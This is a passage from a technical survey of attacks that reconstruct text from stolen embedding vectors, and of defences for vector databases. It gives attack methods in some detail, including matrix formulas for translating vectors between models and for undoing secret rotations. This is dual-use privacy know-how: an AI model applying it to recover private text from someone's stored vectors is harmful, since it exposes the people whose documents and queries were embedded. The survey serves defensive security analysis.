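Vec2Text fails well before that point. An 81-token text needs about 1,200 bits and an OpenAI ada-002 embedding has 49,152, yet the attack recovered only 8% of such texts exactly. Its reconstructions had embeddings very close to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99, but usually did not match the text word for word. This is probably because changing one word of a long text barely moves the embedding, which gives the second network little signal for correcting its guess. If so, the failure on longer texts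 is partly a weakness of this attack and does not show that the embedding protects them. Morris and colleagues expect better systems to recover longer texts, and note that their own results kept improving with more search.

### The 2025 reproducibility study

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) reran the main experiments on 1,000 texts per collection. It recovered 94.0% of the 32-token Wikipedia passages, compared with 92.0% in the original study, and 8.1% of the 81-token web passages, compared with 8.0%. The rerun used the networks that Morris and colleagues had released, so it confirms their measurements but doesn't show that another team could build an equally good attack from scratch.

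Seputis and colleagues could not check the 60.9% result for OpenAI's model at 32 tokens, because Morris and colleagues never released the network behind it. The 128-token version recovered only 4.8% of the 32-token texts. Further tests showed that each network worked best on texts of the length it was trained on, and that the 128-token network was surprisingly bad at 32 tokens. Seputis and colleagues have no firm explanation for this. The dependence on length is an obstacle for an attacker, who can't tell a text's length from its embedding, but probably not a serious one, because the attacker could train networks for several lengths, run them all, and keep the text whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the original.

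Results on unfamiliar collections matched the originals less closely. The BLEU score for Quora questions was almost unchanged, at 95.1. The score fell from 80.7 to 57.7 for a collection of news-related tweets and from 22.8 to 8.6 for biomedical abstracts, but rose from 44.9 to 54.8 for climate claims. Seputis and colleagues suspect that Morris and colleagues used networks with more training than the released ones, and found that some of the original tests used as few as 90 texts.

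They also tried the attack on leaked passwords, which have little meaning for an embedding to capture. The version for OpenAI's model recovered 36% of easy passwords, 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones, while the version for GTR-base recovered none. The result suggests embeddings retain spelling as well as meaning. It is less alarming for security, because the easy passwords averaged only 3.5 tokens and each was embedded alone. A thief could find many such passwords by embedding a list of common ones and looking for a match, and a password in a real knowledge base would normally sit inside a longer chunk.

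### Newer commercial models

OpenAI's ada-002 dates from 2022, so the original results don't show whether newer embedding models leak as much. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted Vec2Text to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and included GTR-base for reference. They trained new networks for all three on about 8.8 million MS MARCO passages, using roughly 770 GPU-hours in total.

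Their test set has five categories of 800 texts, each text between 60 and 80 characters long:

- General instructions, which are requests that users have written for chatbots.
- Health-related instructions, selected from the same source with keywords such as "symptom" and "vaccine".
- Paraphrases of the general instructions, written by a language model.
- Passages from Wikipedia.
- Short pieces of code in Python, JavaScript and SQL.

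The table gives the share of texts that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces.

| Category | GTR-base | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
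| Code | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

Both commercial models leaked more than the older GTR-base in every category. With 800 texts per category, sampling error is only about three percentage points either way, so the gap between 47.4% and 24.5% is real for these two sets. However, Elaasar and Lopes trained each network only once, and another run could give different rates, so they don't treat the table as a general ranking of the embedding models.

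The high rate for health-related instructions is weak evidence about medical records. The instructions are questions for a chatbot, and many follow stock phrasing such as "What are the symptoms of...", which a network can complete from learned patterns once it has the topic. Elaasar and Lopes suggest this explanation but did not test it. They also measured similarity of meaning with BERTScore, which was above 87 out of 100 for all the prose categories. That figure is hard to interpret because they did not use shuffled embeddings to measure how high a network scores by fluent guessing alone. They did not count how many names or numbers the attack recovered.

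The fall from 92% to 47.4% does not show that privacy has improved. GTR-base was the embedding model for both the 92% result and the table's 9.0% result on Wikipedia text, so the experiments must differ in other ways. The biggest difference is probably search effort. Elaasar and Lopes allowed five rounds of correction without beam search, while the 92% result took 50 rounds with it. In the original experiment, removing only beam search cut the rate from 92.0% to 40.6%.

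The two studies also used different training data. Morris and colleagues trained and tested on 32-token Wikipedia passages, whereas Elaasar and Lopes trained on web passages of up to 128 tokens and tested on other kinds of text, perhaps 15 to 20 tokens long. Seputis and colleagues had found that such a mismatch in length makes reconstruction much worse. Two other differences favor Elaasar and Lopes's results, since shorter texts should be easier to recover and their matching rule is more lenient.

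Elaasar and Lopes say that their study is not a matched replication. Its recovery rates are probably well below what an attacker who searched longer could achieve on such short texts, given how much extra search helped in 2023. The study still shows that a version of the attack that used little computation could recover nearly half of one set of short questions from a current commercial model's embeddings.

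### When a thief needs inversion

Most thieves would not need Vec2Text to recover text from an ordinary RAG system, because vector databases usually store the source text next to each vector. The language model needs the text of the retrieved chunks, and the simplest place to keep it is beside the vector. Better protection against inversion would not protect text stored this way.

Morris and colleagues describe a different arrangement, in which a company sends only embeddings to a hosted vector database. The database returns the position of the matching document for each search, and the company looks up the text on its own computers. They present this as how hosted databases work but give no figures for how many customers use them this way. It is probably the less common arrangement, since products often store the text as well, but the companies that choose it are likely to be those with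 the most sensitive documents.

Inversion matters wherever someone can get at the vectors but not the text. Besides hosted search, this can happen in several ways:

- An app embeds messages on a user's phone and sends only the vectors to a server. Song and Raghunathan describe systems that do this to protect privacy, and Zerhoudi and colleagues' proposal for private search relies on the same idea.
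- A company deletes documents to comply with a policy on keeping less data, but retains their embeddings. Elaasar and Lopes point out that it may still be holding recoverable text.
- An operator encrypts the stored text but leaves the vectors readable so that search still works.
- Someone publishes embeddings or passes them to a partner, as OpenAI's guide allows its customers to do.

Search queries may be the most exposed text. They are usually short, and Vec2Text works best on short text. A service that searches by vector must also receive an embedding of each query. Li and colleagues give the example of a search for legal documents, where the query could reveal a client's problem. The 66% exact recovery of Quora questions is a better guide to that risk than any result for longer passages.

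Morris and colleagues conclude that embeddings pose the same threats to privacy as the text itself. In a blog post, the software developer Simon Willison advises people who store embeddings of private data to protect them as well as they would protect the original (Willison, in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*). The conclusion overstates the evidence for 800-token chunks, which nobody in these studies tried to reconstruct. Willison's advice is sensible anyway, because a partial reconstruction can still expose a name or a diagnosis, better attacks may later be used on a stolen copy, and applying the text's access rules to the vectors takes little effort.

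To use Vec2Text, an attacker must know which embedding model produced the vectors and be able to query it. For a popular commercial model, a guess and a paid account may be enough, but a company that runs a private embedding model could block those queries. Later attacks need less access, although according to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), all the reconstruction attacks it compares still require either the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings.

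## Inversion with little or no access to the embedding model

Vec2Text needs the victim's embedding model before the attack to turn about five million texts into matched pairs of text and vector. During the attack, it queries the model to check each guess. Researchers have since shown that an attacker can do without the queries, the pairs or both, although the reconstructions usually get much worse.

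Querying the embedding model during text recovery is the easiest form of access for an attacker to do without. In *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Xiao (2026) trained a network on two million texts and their vectors. The network starts with a blank for every token and fills in all the positions together over eight passes, without embedding its guesses. On 32-token texts, it got 81.3% of tokens right for one open embedding model and 75–79% for two others. An attacker can finish this training before stealing anything, so blocking queries after a breach would be too late to prevent recovery.

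### A few leaked pairs

Inversion is harder without millions of pairs of texts and vectors. In *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024) considered an attacker who can't query the model but has 8,000 documents with their vectors, perhaps from a partial leak. They trained an adapter on top of a public embedding model to imitate the victim model's output, then trained a text generator largely on the imitation vectors.

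They measured the results with ROUGE-L, which scores the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. On a scale of 0 to 100, their attack scored 10 to 22, compared with 5 to 15 for Li and colleagues' method trained on the same 8,000 pairs. At these scores, most of the wording is wrong.

Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, got better results from fewer pairs by replacing the adapter with a single matrix. The attack has three steps:

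1. The attacker trains a decoder, a network that turns vectors into text, on public sentences and vectors from an embedding model of their own. Chen and colleagues used 150,000 sentences and needed three hours on one graphics card.
2. The attacker embeds the leaked texts with that same model, so that each leaked text has two vectors, and calculates the matrix W that best converts the victim's vectors into the attacker's.
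3. The attacker multiplies each stolen vector by W and gives the result to the decoder.

The second step is ordinary least squares, the method for fitting a line to data. Let E_V hold the victim's vectors for the leaked texts, one per row, and let E_A hold the attacker's vectors for the same texts. The best W minimises the total squared difference between E_V W and E_A, and the solution is:

W = (E_Vᵀ E_V)⁻¹ E_Vᵀ E_A

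With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN scored between 38 and 46 on ROUGE-L across six embedding models, including 41 on each of two OpenAI models. Vec2Text scored 10 to 16 when Chen and colleagues trained it on the same number of pairs. ALGEN's decoder scored only 54 on the attacker's own vectors, which need no conversion, so a better decoder would probably raise all of ALGEN's scores.

Chen and colleagues also say that a single pair is enough for a partly successful attack, with a ROUGE-L of about 10 compared with 7 for random vectors. This claim is much weaker than it sounds. The inverse in the formula doesn't exist when there are fewer pairs than numbers in a vector, so the calculation needs a generalised inverse (the Moore–Penrose inverse), which picks the smallest W that fits. If the one leaked text has vector v in the victim's model and a in the attacker's, a stolen vector u becomes:

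uW = (u · v / ‖v‖²) a

The result is always a multiple of a, so the decoder receives a vector along the same line whatever the stolen text was about. The three extra points probably come from common words. With 30 pairs the score passes 20, and the attack starts to distinguish one text from another.

Even with 1,000 pairs, ALGEN loses accuracy on text unlike its decoder's training data. When Chen and colleagues trained the decoder on one web collection and attacked passages from another, ROUGE-L fell to between 15 and 22. The attack also recovered names and numbers poorly. For OpenAI's ada-002, its F1 score for named entities was 22 out of 100 overall, 34 for organisations and 14 for dates.

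Needing fewer pairs saves almost no money for an attacker who can query the model, since 1,000 pairs would cost less than a cent at the price Morris and colleagues gave for 2023. The lower requirement matters to a thief who can't query the model but knows some of the store's contents, such as an employee who uploaded a few hundred files before copying the database.

### Translation without any pairs

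An attacker who has only the stolen vectors can't calculate W, because they can't match any of the vectors to text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that translates between the two sets of vectors without pairs or access to the victim's model. It requires a large number of stolen vectors, an embedding model of the attacker's own, and rough knowledge of what the store contains, such as that it holds English text.

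The method assumes that different embedding models arrange texts in a similar pattern. Two models may give "I love your dog" different numbers, but both will place it near "I love my cat" and far from a tax form. If the patterns are similar enough, software can line them up without knowing which text any point represents, just as a person could match two unlabelled maps of the same country using the distances between towns.

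Vec2vec trains a network to translate vectors between two embedding models, in both directions, under several conditions. A translated vector should look like a genuine one from the target model, and a second network is trained to tell them apart. Translating a vector x to the other model and back should return x, so training reduces the error ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖², where F₁ and F₂ are the two translations. Texts whose vectors were close before translation should also have close vectors afterward. For one pair of models, removing either of the last two conditions cut the share of correct matches from 91% to zero.

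Jha and colleagues tested the translations on batches of 8,192 texts, checking whether each translated vector was closer to the target model's vector for the same text than to its vector for any other text. They used five embedding models. Three are based on Google's BERT, and their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation, so we can learn little about vec2vec from comparing them. Between unrelated models, matching without translation almost never worked, while vec2vec found the right text in 82–100% of cases. It also found the right text in 88–92% of cases between one of the five and Qwen, a much larger and newer model, though in batches of only 1,024.

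The results were less consistent on text unlike the Wikipedia-based training data. Between unrelated models, vec2vec matched 53–100% of 800 tweets but only 1–60% of 8,192 medical records, and it matched less than 30% of the records in 11 of the 14 combinations. Even 1% is far above chance, about 0.01%.

Vec2vec was also slow to train and unreliable. Training took one to seven days on a graphics card, and only 3 of 15 runs between unrelated models reached 80% accuracy. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. A real thief has no correct answers to compare the runs against, and would have to judge them by some other sign, such as whether the translated vectors decode into sensible text.

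*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) largely solved these two problems. It sorts each set of vectors into 20 clusters and matches the clusters by comparing how similar each one is to the others. It uses the matched clusters as reference points to roughly pair individual vectors, then calculates a matrix similar to ALGEN's W from these pairs and refines it over many rounds. The method takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor and matched 96–100% of texts for every pair of the five models, with almost no variation between runs.

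Dar's method also needs less data. In Jha and colleagues' tests, accuracy for one pair of models was 81% with 50,000 stolen vectors and 1% with 10,000. Dar used about 26,000 vectors from each model. A small company's store may still be too small for either method, but many stores are large enough.

Both studies still assume that the two sets of training vectors come from different texts in the same collection. Even for the medical records, Jha and colleagues trained the translator on the victim model's vectors for Wikipedia text. A thief who had stolen only a hospital's vectors would not have those vectors. They would have to line up the medical vectors with whatever medical text they could find, and the patterns might match less well.

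### Topics are easier to recover than words

A good match shows only that the translated vector is closer to the right text than to thousands of others. To recover the text from a match, the thief would need a list of candidates that includes it, and usually has no such list. When the models were unrelated, translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.74 to 0.87 with the correct ones. Even a Vec2Text guess that scores 0.99 can contain false details, so an attack that aims at a translated vector is unlikely to recover exact wording.

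Jha and colleagues therefore tested for less specific information. They embedded the names of 19 topics with the attacker's model and checked which name was closest to each translated tweet. This identified the correct topic for 24–38% of tweets. The correct vectors, produced without translation, did no better, at 24–34%. The translation therefore lost almost no topic information, and the low scores came from the crude method of guessing topics.

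Medical records were harder. The software chose the ten closest of 2,673 disease descriptions, and Jha and colleagues counted a success if at least one applied to the patient. Between unrelated models, this succeeded for 9–36% of records, compared with 3–20% without translation and 76–100% with correct vectors. Translation didn't help in two of the 14 combinations. The translated vectors do leak information, but usually none of the ten diseases a thief obtained would apply to the patient.

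Jha and colleagues also tried to recover text from 50 emails sent at the energy company Enron. They asked GPT-4o whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original, and for the best combination of models it answered yes for 80% of emails. The test is lenient, because an email asking for approval of an expense report became a garbled line about an "upcoming expense statement", which presumably counts as a leak. The 80% figure would be easier to interpret alongside how often GPT-4o answered yes for mismatched emails and reconstructions. The method can give a thief the subject of many messages, and sometimes a name, but not a readable copy.

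### Searching with a language model

Some newer attacks still query the embedding model but do not require training a decoder for each model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents one called ZSinvert. "Zero-shot" means that it works on embedding models it was not trained on.

ZSinvert uses an ordinary language model to write a text one token at a time. At each step, the language model generates 30 continuations for each of 30 partial texts, and ZSinvert keeps the 30 whose embeddings are closest to the stolen vector. In the first pass, the prompt is "tell me a story". In later passes, it is a request for a sentence similar to the best one so far. A correction model then compares the attempts and predicts the original. Zhang and colleagues trained it once, on reconstructions of 400 texts from a single embedding model, and it raised F1 scores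 for three other embedding models by 15 to 27 points.

On 32-token web passages from MS MARCO, ZSinvert's final F1 scores for shared tokens were between 50 and 60. From a passage saying that removing a 45-foot tree costs around $450, it recovered both numbers in a differently worded sentence. The score stayed close to 50 for texts from 16 to 128 tokens long, so greater length doesn't seem to protect a passage's general content from ZSinvert as it protects exact wording from Vec2Text.

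Zhang and colleagues describe the method as needing far fewer queries than Vec2Text, but this is true only when the attacker inverts a handful of texts. Scoring 900 candidates per token takes nearly 29,000 queries for a 32-token text, and nine passes take about 260,000. At that rate, inverting about 20 texts takes more queries than the five million used to train Vec2Text. The number of queries matters little if the embedding model is open, because the attacker can run it locally, but a commercial provider might notice them.

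Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, cut the number to an average of 2,180 per text. Their attack also builds the text token by token, but it scores most candidates with the attacker's own embedding model and sends only the most promising ones to the victim's. Each reply gives the attacker a new matched pair, and the software uses the pairs so far to update a matrix that converts the attacker's vectors into the victim's:

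W = (EᵀE + λI)⁻¹ EᵀẼ

E holds the attacker's vectors for the texts it has sent, and Ẽ holds the victim's vectors for the same texts. The conversion runs in the opposite direction to ALGEN's. The term λI, a small number times the identity matrix, ensures that the inverse exists even after only a few queries. As the conversion improves, the software gives more weight to similarity with the stolen vector relative to the language model's estimate of how natural the text is.

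Kim and colleagues compared the attack with earlier ones on 200 MS MARCO texts, limiting each reconstruction to 32 tokens. The table shows their results for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. BLEU-2 measures how many single words and two-word sequences in the reconstruction match the original text.

| Attack | ROUGE-L | BLEU-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero2Text | 26.08 | 16.42 |
| ALGEN | 14.79 | 2.38 |
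| Vec2Text, first guess only | 9.23 | 2.55 |
| Vec2Text with corrections | 8.91 | 2.44 |
| Huang and colleagues' attack | 6.00 | 1.01 |

Zero2Text scored 1.8 times as high as ALGEN on ROUGE-L and 6.4 times as high as Vec2Text on BLEU-2. Its advantage was similar on medical abstracts. In one example with a different embedding model, Zero2Text recovered the name of BACnet, a communication standard for building automation, while ALGEN produced a sentence about "data structures".

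The test setup favours Zero2Text, though. Kim and colleagues limited the other attacks to 1,000 training pairs from a different collection, whereas Vec2Text normally trains on five million. ALGEN can also reuse its 1,000 pairs for every stolen vector, while Zero2Text needs about 2,180 new queries for each one, or about 436,000 for the 200 test texts. The result shows that Zero2Text is the best of these attacks for recovering a few texts on an unknown subject without preparation. Someone who can query the model freely and has time to train would do better with Vec2Text. Elaasar and Lopes used it to recover up to 47.4% of short texts exactly from a smaller OpenAI model, a much better result than Zero2Text's ROUGE-L of 26.

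### Identifying a hidden embedding model

ZSinvert and Zero2Text require the attacker to know which model to query. *Embedding Inference Attack* (July 2026) shows that an outsider can sometimes identify the model from search results alone, without seeing any vectors, scores or rankings.

The attacker needs a copy of the documents, so the attack suits a service that searches public material. They build a replica of the search system with each candidate embedding model and send the same query to every replica and to the real service. They compare each replica's results with the service's using the Jaccard index, which is the number of documents the two sets of results share divided by the number that appear in either. If the index is below 1, the attacker rules out that candidate.

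The study tested 13 open models on about 7,400 web passages. With three documents per result, 1,249 of 7,433 ordinary questions were each enough to separate the right model from all the others, and with five documents, 4,547 were. Random strings of letters and instructions such as "Short answer only" worked better. All 11 of each succeeded, probably because no document matches them well and each model picks different poor matches. In a test with AnythingLLM, an open-source RAG application, the chatbot usually refused to answer random strings, but the application still displayed the chunks it had retrieved.

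A minimum similarity score blocks much of this. At a threshold of 0.6, none of the nonsense queries worked and the number of useful questions fell from 1,249 to 194. But the right threshold depends on the embedding model. At 0.6, one model's search quality was unaffected, while LaBSE lost nearly all its relevant results. Hiding the retrieved chunks would also help, but users could no longer check where an answer came from.

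The attack fails if the real model isn't among the candidates, and it reveals no text. Since the documents have to be public, the main secrets at risk would be users' queries, if someone also obtained the query vectors. The study gives the example of pupils who mention a relative's illness while asking for help with homework.

### Access requirements compared

The table lists the attacks by what they require. The scores come from different tests and measure different things, so they give only a rough idea of which attack recovers more.

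| Attack | Access to the victim's model | Matched pairs | Text tested | Quality of recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vec2Text (2023) | Queries for training and recovery | About 5 million | 32 to 128 tokens | Up to 92% exact at 32 tokens; 8% at about 81 |
| Xiao | Queries for training only | 2 million | 32 tokens | 75–81% of tokens correct |
| Huang and colleagues | None | 8,000 | Question-answer pairs, film reviews, news | ROUGE-L 10–22 |
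| ALGEN | None | 1,000 | Web sentences | ROUGE-L 38–46; 15–22 on unfamiliar text |
| vec2vec | None | None, but tens of thousands of stolen vectors | Tweets, emails, medical records | Topics and fragments |
| ZSinvert | Queries for recovery | None | 16 to 128 tokens | F1 about 50–60 |
| Zero2Text | Queries for recovery | None | Up to 32 tokens | ROUGE-L 19–26 on MS MARCO |

*Embedding Inference Attack* incorrectly lists ALGEN as needing only leaked vectors, without their texts. The texts are needed to calculate W.

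The low-access attacks add little risk for a company that uses a popular embedding model, because a thief can query that model directly. They matter more for a company that trains or adapts its own model and keeps it private. If no matched pairs leak, vec2vec and its successor are the only attacks in the table that still apply, and neither study tested its attack on a private model. Keeping the model private probably stops a thief from recovering exact wording, but it may not hide what the documents are about.

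## Shadow Queries and other ways to protect stored vectors

Encrypting vectors with an ordinary cipher would make them useless if stolen, but the database could no longer search them, because a good cipher hides which texts are similar. Protected vectors that the database can still search must show at least roughly which texts are similar, and inversion attacks also rely on that information.

### Adding noise

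The simplest defence adds a small random amount to every number in a vector. Morris and colleagues tested it against their own attack, Vec2Text, by storing φ(x) + λε instead of φ(x), where ε contains random numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1 and λ sets the amount of noise. They used the GTR-base embedding model, cut the texts to 32 tokens and allowed ten rounds of correction. NDCG@10 measures search quality from 0 to 1, and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

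| Noise λ | Search quality (NDCG@10) | Text recovery (BLEU) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Noise at λ = 0.01 reduced search quality by 2% and the attack's score by 87%. In a vector of 768 numbers, this noise has a total length of about 0.28, which is large for a vector of length 1. But random noise in so many dimensions is nearly at right angles to any given query, so it shifts each dot product by only about 0.01. Vec2Text's correction network takes the whole difference between two vectors as input, so it is affected by all of the noise.

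The attack in this test was trained only on clean vectors. Morris and colleagues therefore recommended noise only against "naive" attacks, and suggested that training on noisy vectors might help an attacker.

*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that adapts to the noise, assuming the attacker can query only a noisy version of the embedding model. Embedding one text ten times is enough to estimate the noise level to within about 1%. The attacker then trains a network to remove noise, using Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that calculates the network's average error from noisy vectors alone. The attacker then trains a version of Vec2Text on the cleaned vectors. Both the stolen vector and the embedding of each guess are cleaned. Otherwise, the difference between them would include noise from both, with a length of about 0.39 instead of 0.28.

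This attack reached a BLEU score of 49 on GTR-base at λ = 0.01. Ordinary Vec2Text scored 63 on clean vectors and 13 on the noisy ones, which rose to 19 when Wang and colleagues trained it on noisy vectors without the cleaning step. Doubling the noise to 0.02 lowered the new attack's score only to 40.

A real attacker would often have an easier task. If a company adds noise to vectors from a public embedding model, the attacker can query that model for clean vectors and train the cleaning network on exact answers. The noise that lowered search quality by 2% therefore protects vectors much less than the 2023 test suggested.

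### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turns noise into a guarantee. Let M be the procedure that adds the noise. For any two vectors x and x′, and any set S of possible outputs, the basic version requires:

P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ S)

The number ε is the privacy budget. With ε = 0.1, any output is almost equally likely for every text, so a thief can't tell which text produced it. With ε = 10, an output can be 22,000 times as likely for one text as for another. The guarantee covers every attack, including future ones, but it conflicts with search because it hides the differences between stored vectors that search relies on.

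Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, measured the conflict between privacy and search accuracy on 500 Wikipedia texts. At ε = 100, which is far too weak to be a meaningful privacy guarantee, a search found only 55.8% of the true ten nearest neighbours. At ε = 10 it found 0.4%. The real loss of accuracy is greater, because they set the noise as if two vectors of length 1 could differ by at most 1, when the maximum is 2.

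Kim and colleagues tested Zero2Text, their language-model search attack, against a looser variant of differential privacy that replaces ε with ε times the distance between the two vectors. This variant makes similar texts hard to tell apart but leaves very different ones distinguishable. The table gives their results on medical abstracts for a mechanism based on the Laplace distribution, one of two they tried. They state the budget as ε/d, where d is the number of dimensions. The middle column is calculated for a vector of 1,536 numbers from the standard form of the mechanism, whose noise has a typical length of d/ε.

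| Budget ε/d | Approximate noise per number | Zero2Text's ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 0 | 25.6 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 25.1 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 24.1 |
| 1 | 0.026 | 22.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 19.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 13.8 |

The noise levels overlap with those in the Vec2Text test, but the attacks were very different. Zero2Text kept 94% of its score at about 0.013 per number, while Vec2Text lost most of its own at 0.01. Zero2Text ranks candidate texts largely by cosine similarity, much as a search engine does, so noise that leaves search intact probably leaves the attack intact too. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that ZSinvert, which also ranks candidates this way, kept its accuracy at noise of 0.01. Wang and colleagues got far worse results from ZSinvert at that level, with a token F1 of 15 out of 100, and neither paper explains the difference. Zero2Text's score also had less room to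 fall, since a ROUGE-L of 26 already means that most of the wording is wrong.

Kim and colleagues conclude that differential privacy fails, since even under the strongest setting Zero2Text did about as well as ALGEN did with no defence. However, that setting nearly halved Zero2Text's score. They did not measure search quality, but the setting adds about as much noise per number as the level that destroyed search in the Vec2Text test. Differential privacy can therefore limit this attack, though probably only at privacy budgets where the database is of little use.

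### Secret scaling and secret rotation

Some defences transform every vector with a secret key without losing any search quality. One multiplies each vector by the same secret number c, which leaves every cosine unchanged but offers no protection. If the original vectors had length 1, dividing a stolen vector by its length restores the original, apart from a possible change of sign. With c = 7, the toy query (0.6, 0.8, 0) becomes (4.2, 5.6, 0), which has length 7, and dividing by 7 restores (0.6, 0.8, 0).

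A secret rotation is harder to undo. The owner multiplies each vector by a secret matrix Q whose transpose is also its inverse, so that QᵀQ = I. Dot products survive:

(Qx) · (Qy) = xᵀQᵀQy = x · y

The owner rotates each query with the same Q, and the database returns exactly the results it would without the defence. Chakraborttii and colleagues applied a random rotation to 500 vectors, and Vec2Text's ROUGE-L score fell from 20.7 to 7.3, about what it scored on vectors that were almost pure noise. When they reversed the rotation, the score rose to 21.5. They argue that a thief with access to the server could read Q from its configuration files. An owner can avoid that by keeping Q off the server and rotating vectors before sending them.

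That precaution doesn't help if the thief knows some of the stored texts. If the rows of X are the original vectors of those texts and the rows of Y are their rotated versions, then Y = XQᵀ. With as many independent pairs as dimensions, 768 for GTR-base, X has an inverse and the thief can compute Qᵀ = X⁻¹Y. ALGEN uses the same kind of calculation, but here the result is exact. With fewer pairs, the thief still recovers the part of each stolen vector that lies in the directions the known texts cover. Even a thief with no pairs might succeed, because vec2vec and its successor line up two sets of vectors by their shape, which a rotation doesn't change, but neither study tested this on a secretly rotated store.

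### Encryption that preserves distances

Fuchsbauer, Ghosal and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Distance-Comparison-Preserving Symmetric Encryption*, combined scaling with noise in a scheme called Scale-And-Perturb. The encrypted form of x is:

f(x) = sx + δ

The factor s is secret. The perturbation δ looks random but comes from a secret key, so the owner can recompute it and recover x. If y is closer to x than z is by more than a margin β, then f(y) is also closer to f(x) than f(z) is. Limiting the length of δ to sβ/4 guarantees this. After scaling, the two distances differ by more than sβ, and perturbing the vectors changes each distance by at most sβ/2, so their order stays the same.

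Anyone who runs or copies the database can learn roughly how far apart all the stored texts are, including which ones are near-duplicates. A thief who knows the embedding model can learn more by dividing each vector by its length, which removes most of the effect of s and leaves x plus noise with a length of up to β/4. Against this thief, the core scheme protects the text about as well as plain noise of the same size. A vendor can add a secret shuffle of the numbers within each vector, but a shuffle is a kind of rotation, so known pairs could reveal it too.

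IronCore Labs' *how it works* says that its product Cloaked AI uses this technique, and acknowledges a trade-off between security and usability. The company has an obvious interest in calling the result encryption. Most customers will take that word to mean that the data is unreadable without the key, but the protection here is weaker than that.

The free programming library *vec_ssap 1.0.1*, documented on docs.rs, offers both the original scheme and a variant that appears much less safe. The variant uses one fixed secret direction for every perturbation and varies only the length. Anyone who found that direction could remove it from every vector and lose only one dimension out of hundreds. According to the documentation, an attacker has only a one in 16.7 million chance of guessing the length, but a computer can try that many values very quickly.

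### Storing questions instead of documents

These methods all store an altered version of the document's own vector. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes SHAQ, a method that replaces the document's vector in the database with the vectors of questions the document could answer.

The owner trusts their own computers and the language model that reads the documents, but not the company that hosts the database. Feng and colleagues assume that the host is "honest-but-curious", meaning that it runs searches correctly but may read whatever it stores. An outsider who steals the vectors is in the same position. Both can also query the embedding model. The method works as follows:

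1. A language model reads a document and writes ten short queries that someone might use to find it.
2. Software groups similar queries together and picks one at random from each group. In the experiments it sorted ten queries into ten groups, so this step did nothing.
3. The embedding model turns each query into a vector.
4. The owner stores these vectors in shuffled order, together with those for all the other documents, and keeps a list of which vector belongs to which document.
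5. When a user searches, the database finds the stored vectors closest to the user's query, and the list gives the matching documents.

For an abstract about the protein TSPAN7, one of the ten queries was "Does TSPAN7 overexpression reduce tumor burden in multiple myeloma?" The list in step 4 has to stay with the owner, because the shuffling would be pointless if the host had it.

The method requires one language-model call per document, another whenever a document changes, and ten times the storage. With 768 numbers per vector, a million documents would need about 31 gigabytes instead of 3. Feng and colleagues used a model with 32 billion parameters and did not report running times or prices.

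They tested the method on ten public collections, using 100 queries for each and cutting documents to 32 tokens. They also ran Vec2Text on 100 stored vectors from each collection. The table shows averages over the ten collections. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words the recovered text shares with the document, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Protection | Search quality (NDCG@10) | Text recovery (ROUGE-1) |
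| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.431 | 91.2 |
| Noise, λ = 0.01 | 0.429 | 39.5 |
| Shadow queries | 0.415 | 27.1 |
| Shadow queries, attacker knows the method | 0.415 | 33.8 |

The loss of search quality was small on average and came mostly from two collections. One matches arguments with counterarguments and the other matches questions with similar questions, so users' queries in these collections don't resemble questions about a document. On the one collection that Feng and colleagues also tested at full length, shadow queries raised search quality from 0.592 to 0.649, perhaps because a longer text provides more material for the generated questions. This result is encouraging for real systems, which store longer chunks.

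The recovery scores make shadow queries look safer than they are. Feng and colleagues also measured how many words the true shadow queries share with their documents. The queries had an average ROUGE-1 of 27.6, and Vec2Text's output scored 27.1. The attack therefore recovered about as much of the document as it would have by reconstructing each query perfectly. It probably did reconstruct many of them almost word for word, since it works best on short texts. The defence limits the information in the vector but does little to stop an attacker from recovering it.

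How much this matters depends on what the queries reveal. A stored query about whether Company A will acquire Company B reveals the secret, even though it shares few words with the memo. The language model's instructions call for diverse, concise queries but don't exclude names or other sensitive details. Together, a document's ten queries contained an average of 65% of its tokens.

The attacker in the table's last row tries to collect all ten by taking one stored vector and the nine most similar to it, decoding them and asking a language model to piece the document together. This raised recovery only modestly, apparently because the vectors of queries about different aspects of a document are often far apart. But an attacker could still learn from ungrouped queries. Decoding the whole store would give a list of questions that its documents answer, and recurring names would help to sort them.

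SHAQ does not protect users' own queries, because the host receives their vectors unaltered. Its comparison with noise also needs care, because Feng and colleagues attacked the noisy vectors with a version of Vec2Text trained on clean ones. Noise would have protected the vectors less well against Wang and colleagues' attack, and the advantage of shadow queries would probably have been larger.

### Training a network to hide the text

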